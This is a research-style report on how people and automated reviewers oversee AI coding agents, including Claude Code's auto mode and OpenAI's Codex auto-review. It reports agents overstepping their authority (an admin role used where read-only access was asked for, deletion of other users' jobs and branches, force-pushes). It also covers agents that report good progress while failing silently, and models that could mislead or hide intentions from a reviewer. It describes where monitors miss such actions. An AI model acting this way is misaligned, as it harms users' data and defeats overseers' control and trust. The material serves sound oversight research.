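These figures come from Claude's classification of each call. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The figures for involvement are therefore upper limits on what was visible in the data. But a customer may have people review the work later, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also could not join separate calls into complete runs, or always tell a real action from a simulated one.

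Only 0.8% of the actions in this sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. If every tool call had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Such actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so an overseer needs to know the rate for the agent in question.

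Fewer people now start by approving every action than in February, because Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In Anthropic's June analysis, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The analysis excluded sessions with no user interacting. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity but has not yet studied them in the same way.

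### How well people find errors in a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display would help people check an agent's work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's ordinary display to run three tasks at once: solving the aquarium problem, ordering a pizza and listing a website's tuna appetiser recipes. Nearly everyone got the aquarium problem wrong. One of nine completed pizza orders and five of ten recipe lists were also wrong.

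The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This suggests a problem with the flowchart, which shows the process without the details that contain the error.

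In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
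| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they raised two fewer false alarms. The differences in time and confidence are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

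The conditions probably favoured the overseer. Participants knew their job was to look for errors, and they could use a browser to do the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. The researchers also wrote the checklists and highlights by hand, and software that produced them could introduce mistakes. Even so, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display.

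### Whether the overseer can act in time

Recognising an error prevents harm only if there is still time to act. The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of a failure and harm that cannot be undone. An overseer can prevent the harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < intervention window

The time to stop includes any delay before the command takes effect. The condition applies to each failure separately, so an overseer who can stop a slowly growing error in time may be far too slow to stop a deletion.

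Suppose an agent starts a nine-second deletion, as happened to one company's database, and there is no backup. An overseer watching the trace might need four seconds to notice the command, five to understand it and two to stop it, a total of 11 seconds, which is too late to save the data. An alert that cuts detection to one second reduces the total to eight. This is enough only if the overseer is already at the screen and the stop button cancels the deletion itself, and even then much of the data may have been lost.

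An overseer who glances at the trace once every five minutes has almost no chance of stopping the deletion. If deciding and stopping take seven seconds, the glance has to fall within the first two seconds of the deletion, which has a probability of 2 in 300, or less than 1%.

Lengthening the window is usually easier than speeding up the person. If the system keeps deleted data for 24 hours where the agent cannot reach it, the window grows from nine seconds to a day, and a daily check of the log may be enough. If that isn't possible, the deployer can withhold permission to delete or require approval before each deletion.

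A long window does not help if the failure has no visible sign, as with the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group. Passi and Singh point out that more reliable agents can make such failures harder to notice, because people become complacent when nearly every run succeeds.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have long asked how many machines one person can handle at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave this number the name "fan-out" and related it to how long a robot can work alone and how long a person must spend on it. A common version of the formula is:

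number of agents = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the overseer needs to put it back on course. Suppose an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. While it works alone, the overseer can spend three minutes on each of four other agents, so one person can oversee 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 agents.

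This calculation leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds that waiting time to the interaction time. In the example, three minutes of waiting reduces the number of agents one person can supervise to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

When Cummings and Mitchell applied this to a simulation of several drones, the predicted number fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation and did not realise a drone needed them. Even in a system where operators had to deal only with exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%. The experiment had only 12 participants, split between four levels of automation, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that waiting matters.

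The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The agents are alike and independent, so trouble with one does not cause trouble with another.
- The overseer deals with one agent at a time and loses no time in switching between them.
- Requests for attention arrive at convenient intervals and never pile up.
- The overseer knows when an agent needs attention.

Even when all four hold, the result is a maximum. Five agents that each need three minutes in every 15 would take up all of the overseer's time, leaving none for a break or an unexpected problem. Remote assistance for driverless cars raises the same staffing question.

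Neglect time also depends partly on the person. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits it into the time a robot can actually operate alone and the time a human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, but the overseer's estimate affects how much of that time they use. In the study, the two most common older formulas overestimated how many robots a person could supervise.

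Agents that fail silently break the assumption that the overseer knows when to step in. Suppose an agent goes off course after 12 minutes but keeps reporting good progress, and the overseer discovers the problem after 57 minutes. Someone who takes 57 minutes as the neglect time will calculate that one person can supervise 57 ÷ 3 + 1 = 20 agents, but the correct figure, if no agent is to wait, is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. This overestimate grows as failures stay hidden for longer.

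The formula also does not account for the intervention window. Even with only two agents, an overseer who spends three minutes helping one cannot stop a nine-second deletion by the other. The formula is useful for keeping work on course when a delay only wastes time, but preventing irreversible harm requires limits or automatic checks that work while the overseer is busy.

Scheduled checks can partly compensate for silent failures. An overseer could spend three minutes on each agent every 15 minutes, whether or not it reports trouble. One person could then again supervise five agents, provided that three minutes is enough to find the problem. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, people spent almost four minutes on each answer and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. To find out how many agents one person can supervise, a deployer would therefore have to plant errors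 in real work and measure how many the overseer finds as the number of agents increases.

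## Can an automated reviewer take the person's place?

Human approvers tire, and people who watch a trace often react too late, so developers have begun to let a second model decide whether to approve actions. The best-documented automated reviewer is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path between approving every action and switching the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode by default on every plan. On the published figures, auto mode blocks far more planted dangers than people who click through prompts do, but it is weak at judging whether the user agreed to an action.

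### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic's March design sorts them into three tiers:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions covered by a user's narrow standing rule.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, the software that records each change to a project.
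- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode suspends broad standing rules, such as permission for any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.

The reviewer works in two steps. First, the model does a fast check, giving a single yes-or-no answer with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the fast check, so the slower one runs only when there is some sign of danger.

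More than 20 rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security or bypassing review on shared systems. The reviewer has to assess what an action would do, even if the command looks harmless. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer assesses the script. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than requested.

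### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

Claude Code also withholds the results of tool calls from the reviewer, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. For example, if a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the reviewer sees the attempt, which the user never requested, but not the file. A separate scan checks tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

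Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A drawback of the chosen design is that if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since found a safer way to give the reviewer a few of the missing facts. For example, before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

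The reviewer judges only actions, so it can stop a harmful action even when the agent hides its reasons. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, however, may catch a harmful plan whose individual steps look harmless.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent can delegate part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. This creates a gap in the review because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anything in that instruction then looks authorised, even if the user never wanted it.

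Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the subagent starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison, and can refuse the delegation. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the usual review. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its whole history, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. If this check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, but with a warning attached. The subagent has already acted by then, so the warning can only limit what the main agent does next.

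### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only overturn blocks, so it removes false alarms at the price of more misses.

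The 17% is the most informative figure, because an agent had actually attempted those actions while trying to help. It is about nine of the 52 cases, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast check, so the result may look better than it would on new cases.

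Results under deliberate attack vary widely. None of 720 attempts succeeded in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Auto mode missed 7% of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that a researcher's attacks succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

### Why most alarms are false

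Suppose an agent submits 10,000 actions for review and ten of them are dangerous. The March error rates then give these expected results:

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 99% | 83% |

The slower check removes about 809 false alarms and lets one more dangerous action through, but about five in six of the remaining alarms are still false. About 48 of the 10,000 actions would have to be dangerous for half of the alarms to be genuine.

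The number of actions a reviewer blocks is weak evidence of how much danger it has averted. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions had at least one block, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if each session sent 26 harmless actions for review, and each had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, false alarms alone would produce the same figure (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%).

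False alarms are less disruptive here than when a person has to answer each one. The agent is told why its action was blocked and usually finds another route, so a false alarm typically leads to a single retry.

### When the decision returns to a person

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user, who can approve the action to be retried. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

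Scattered false alarms would rarely trigger this handover. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless reviewed actions to accumulate 20 false alarms. In practice, false alarms come in clusters. A reviewer without the information that a company trusts a certain server may block every attempt to use it, so Anthropic advises administrators to list their trusted systems.

A person who looked only at blocked actions would have a much easier job than one who has to approve every action. In the example above, that person would see about 48 requests, eight of them dangerous, instead of 10,000 with ten dangerous ones. People might stay more alert at that rate, though nobody has shown that they do. The person would still never see the one or two dangerous actions that the reviewer wrongly allowed, because only blocked actions can reach them.

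The handover also fails when nobody is there. In the March design, an unattended run ended once it reached either limit. Under the rules in *Permission modes*, the agent instead keeps working and can make further attempts, though the blocked action still does not run. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, so it consults its user less often.

When Claude Code recognises that a command would delete a vital folder, such as the user's home directory, it asks the user directly in the terminal and shows a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't answer in time, it refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses any further command of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

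Users can also require a prompt for chosen actions, such as every upload to a shared code repository. These rules match the opening words of a command, so an upload command that starts differently may not trigger the prompt.

### Why consent is hard to judge

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might decide to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The user has allowed some changes but hasn't mentioned overwriting anyone's work. Earlier approvals cause the same problem, because permission for one action does not cover every similar action that follows. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

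The rules now specify when a user's consent counts. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, stay blocked whatever the user says, and anyone who wants them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For other dangerous actions, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too vague unless the user also names the branch to overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing permission.

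A user can also forbid an action. If they write "don't push", the reviewer should block every upload until they lift the restriction. But the reviewer has to find the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, and when a session grows long, Claude Code condenses the earlier messages, which can remove it. For anything that needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, which blocks the action before the reviewer is involved.

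Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer on this kind of judgment in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to tidy up simulated computer systems, such as cancelling an old job or deleting unused branches (separate lines of work on the same code). Each system also contained similar items that the agent had no permission to touch, such as another user's job with a similar number. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

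Part of the problem was that 93 of the changes were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer does not check. The simulated systems kept their records in such files, so an agent that could not find the proper command could delete a job by editing a list. The reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it checked (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%).

Anthropic had used "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of vague requests whose risky interpretations auto mode would block. In Ji and colleagues' test, 17 of 22 unauthorised actions got through in the branch tasks and 17 of 32 in the job tasks. A likely reason is that the reviewer receives no tool results, so it often cannot tell whose branch or job the agent is about to delete.

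Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they made their cases deliberately hard. They also tested only one agent model, in April 2026, before Anthropic made several changes to the reviewer. Their result is best read as a measure of how well the reviewer handles unclear permission, where a person who knows what they meant has the clearest advantage.

### How the reviewer compares with people

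The experiment with 1,053 testers also shows how far the reviewer's misses overlap with people's. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a person approved, and that people blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining cells follow from these figures:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
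| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The reviewer alone missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (11.0%). If either the person or the reviewer could have stopped a command, 110 (10.4%) would still have got through. Adding a person who behaved like these testers would therefore have stopped six more dangerous commands, but it would also have brought back all the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

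The person added so little partly because the person and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some of the commands may have looked less dangerous to both.

The reviewer's block rate, unlike the testers', stayed the same throughout a session. But the comparison covers only clearly dangerous commands and omits the reviewer's false alarm rate on the same sessions. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% is based on far fewer separate judgments than 1,053. And since the testers had no project of their own to protect, the experiment could not measure the advantage a real user has in knowing what they agreed to.

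### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

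The two groups may not be comparable. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users had chosen it, and they may have been more experienced or worked on different tasks. Some people in the manual group may also have had broad standing rules, which auto mode suspends. If so, part of the harm came from commands that no person reviewed.

A larger problem is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, there would be 63 flagged cases of serious harm per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. These flagging rates are hypothetical because Anthropic does not give the real ones. The comparison adds little to the experiment until someone grades a random sample of all sessions or assigns users to the two modes at random.

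### How OpenAI's reviewer differs

OpenAI released a rival system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces to limit which files and networks a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default Codex can usually write only to the current workspace and has no network access. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex needs to cross the boundary, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

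*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration, based on OpenAI's internal use, of how much an automated reviewer reduces interruptions. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

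OpenAI's reviewing agent receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually sees the visible updates and tool call results of the agent under review, but not that agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, so it could look up who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. The extra material can also expose the reviewer to misleading explanations or planted instructions.

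Codex also hands control back sooner, interrupting the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too, and some refusals cannot be overridden.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, missing 9.7%, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Comparing this 9.7% with Anthropic's 17% does not show which product is better, because OpenAI generated its dangerous cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign, or do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

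### Whether related models share blind spots

In auto mode, one Claude model usually reviews another. The reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and if that model is unavailable, Claude Code can fall back on the model running the session. If the agent takes a dangerous action because it misread the user's request, a closely related reviewer may misread it in the same way.

One version of this problem has a fairly simple remedy, which is to have the reviewer work in a separate conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rate actions for risk or correctness. Models often rated an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier work in the same conversation than when they saw it in a fresh one. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Telling a model in a fresh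 conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Auto mode's reviewer works from a separate, stripped-down record, which should avoid most of this bias.

Starting the reviewer in a fresh conversation does not give it knowledge that both it and the model under review lack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between models that were individually more accurate. A reviewer from another developer might therefore help, but less so as the leading models improve.

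Anthropic's figures are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. The reviewer missed 17% of the actions an agent had actually chosen to take but only 11% of the commands experimenters had planted. Shared blind spots would produce such a difference, but so could the greater subtlety of the real cases or the changes Anthropic made to the reviewer between the two tests. A better test would give reviewers from several developers the same real cases of overreach and compare which ones each reviewer missed.

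The reviewer still did far better than people in the experiment with the testers, despite any blind spots it had. Overlapping errors matter more when a deployer adds further model-based checks to improve safety. Two reviewers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss only 2.9% if their errors were independent, but 8.5% if one failed on half of the cases that the other misses. A sandbox or a fixed rule can also have gaps, but it does not depend on a model's interpretation of what the user meant, so it is more likely to stop an action that both the agent and its reviewer have misjudged.

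## Why do overseers miss failures, and what helps them?

People still have to catch what an automated reviewer misses and judge the finished work. They often fail at this even when they are trying. Psychologists described many of the reasons decades ago in people who supervised older machines, and experiments have begun to show which of those reasons also apply to people who supervise AI agents.

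### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation can leave its operator less able to cope when it fails. Once a machine does the routine work, the operator is left with the hardest part, which is to watch for the unexpected and take over when it happens. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Bainbridge's main finding as a loss of skill at this task. Mitchell and colleagues add that the operator loses awareness of the situation.

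Suppose an agent fails at one task in ten and a developer repairs its failures. In 100 tasks, the developer gets ten chances to practise. If a better agent fails at one task in 100, the developer gets only one, probably on a harder problem.

Better automation can make the whole arrangement safer even when the overseer misses a larger share of failures. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 1% while the overseer's miss rate rises from 20% to 80%, the number of missed failures per 100 tasks still drops from 2 to 0.8. But it would be a mistake to give the better agent more dangerous work on the assumption that the overseer still catches four failures in five.

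### Why people miss rare failures

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the older research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. It reports that people detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become rarer and as the watch goes on. They also check a machine less as its failure rate falls, a habit researchers call automation complacency.

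Some of this decline would happen even if attention never lapsed. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, or ability to tell danger from harmlessness, from the threshold at which the observer raises an alarm. Suppose harmless actions vary in how suspicious they look, following a bell curve, and dangerous actions follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. An overseer who wants to make as few errors as possible, and minds a miss no more than a false alarm, would do best with these thresholds:

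| Share of actions that are dangerous | Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless action | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The overseer's sensitivity is the same in every row. The threshold rises because, when danger is rare, most actions that look suspicious are harmless. To get back to a 16% miss rate when only 1% of actions are dangerous, the overseer would have to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

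Real overseers also tire. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Inattentive operators have also contributed to fatal accidents with automated vehicles.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people supervised a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in others, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in the rest. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it.

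A visible failure made people more careful, but one correct task afterward may have been enough to put them at ease. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases are too few to estimate the size of the drop precisely, and participants may have noticed defects they didn't resolve.

### Accepting the machine's answer

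Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it from aviation and monitoring tasks. People overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its bad advice.

They also cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort could be larger with agents, because accepting finished work takes one click and rejecting it may mean hours of repair. But annotation is much simpler than supervising an agent, so the experiment cannot show how often overseers of agents leave errors uncorrected.

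Anchoring is a related bias, in which people's judgments shift towards the first answer they see. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. In another study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. An agent's overseer almost always sees the agent's answer first, because people delegate to avoid working out the answer themselves. The evidence comes from shorter exchanges, so we can only infer how strongly this anchors people during long tasks.

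### Losing track of what the agent is doing

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) shows that people can lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means, even while watching closely. Participants followed an agent as it worked in a web browser. Seven lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. Seven also missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. Some coped with the flow of information by following one source and ignoring the rest.

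Developers who don't watch live have a slower version of the same problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers understood the code less well because they had not written it, and one described spending a long time working out how to change a font size. Each time the agent made a repair, the developer had to review everything again because the repair might have altered other parts of the code.

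### The shortcuts developers take

These developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked. Most of their effort went into reviewing the result, and they had found ways to do that faster. Besides treating the plan as an account of the work, they relied on three other shortcuts:

- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
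- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

Dissanayake and colleagues' hidden defects passed the automatic checks, so an overseer using the first shortcut would miss them. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function but will often miss a wrong calculation inside a function that looks sensible. The last shortcut removes scrutiny where the overseer is weakest. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

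Another developer felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* defends the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The shortcuts also do less harm in some settings. The developers gave agents fairly small tasks and relaxed their checks for prototypes, while one who worked on a larger system still read and approved every line. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. People are therefore especially likely to miss a hidden failure in a task that feels safe.

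### Whether people lose skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors detect growths. It compares colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

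The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Bengio and colleagues report it as "6%", which understates it, because the detection rate fell by about a fifth.

The doctors did not switch at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. Workload may also have contributed. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

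A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
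|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss among the Norwegian doctors may have faded. The Norwegian doctors, who were experienced, may also never have come to rely on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps. People who supervise agents usually keep using them, so the Polish setting is the closer match, although the Polish study has a weaker design.

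### Whether agents wear down their overseers

In a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents do less of the work themselves and face more material than they can read. They get used to approving quickly, and over time they lose the expertise and critical judgment that supervision requires. Beginners may never acquire that expertise.

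Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop in training, though they do not measure it. A tired overseer tends to approve work that comes with a fluent, confident summary. If a developer trains the agent on those approvals, the agent learns to produce work that is easy to approve, and overseers scrutinise it even less.

The evidence on people supervising agents shows that they miss hidden defects while feeling confident, lose track of events and take shortcuts. These are momentary failures or work habits, and they don't show that months of supervising agents make a person worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of such a decline on older automation, other uses of AI and developers' own accounts of their declining attention. They cite, for example, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Bengio and colleagues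 cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but people who think less critically may use AI more.

A direct test would follow overseers for months and measure how many planted failures they catch and how well they do the work unaided. It would then compare them with similar people who work without agents.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that search engine users judge results, whereas agent users have to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These reasons suggest that adaptation may be hard, but they don't show that it must fail. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners, which could be a sign of adaptation,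 though nobody knows whether they catch more of its mistakes.

### What the remedies have achieved

Langer and colleagues say effective oversight can be measured partly by whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them. Few remedies have been shown to help overseers do this. Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 remedies but test none of them. The table compares the main proposals with the display experiments from earlier sections.

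| Remedy | Effect on detection | Effect on confidence or satisfaction | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing, or deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Less over-reliance on AI advice; no result reported for agents | Users may like it less | No figure reported |
| Planted failures, rotation and training (Mitchell and colleagues) | No result reported | No result reported | No figure reported |
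| Approval screen that links the evidence (Hossain and colleagues) | Bad requests blocked rose from 45.0% to 75.8% | Not compared here | 33.2 s per decision, up from 16.3 s |
| Checklist linked to the trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | None: 13 of 24 wrong answers recognised with either display | More confidence in wrong answers | 230 s to recognise a wrong answer, down from 271 s |

#### Pauses and prior judgments

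Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by having them record their own view first. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that these functions can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues caution that users may prefer systems without them.

The method is harder to apply to an agent, because an overseer who works out the answer independently has done the agent's job. An easier version would be to write down beforehand what a correct result must look like. The fruit-fly researcher did something similar when he checked that the left and right legs moved in opposite phase.

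Interrupting overseers during a task can also help, as the alert did in Li and colleagues' experiment, though most participants still missed the compromised agent.

#### Planted failures

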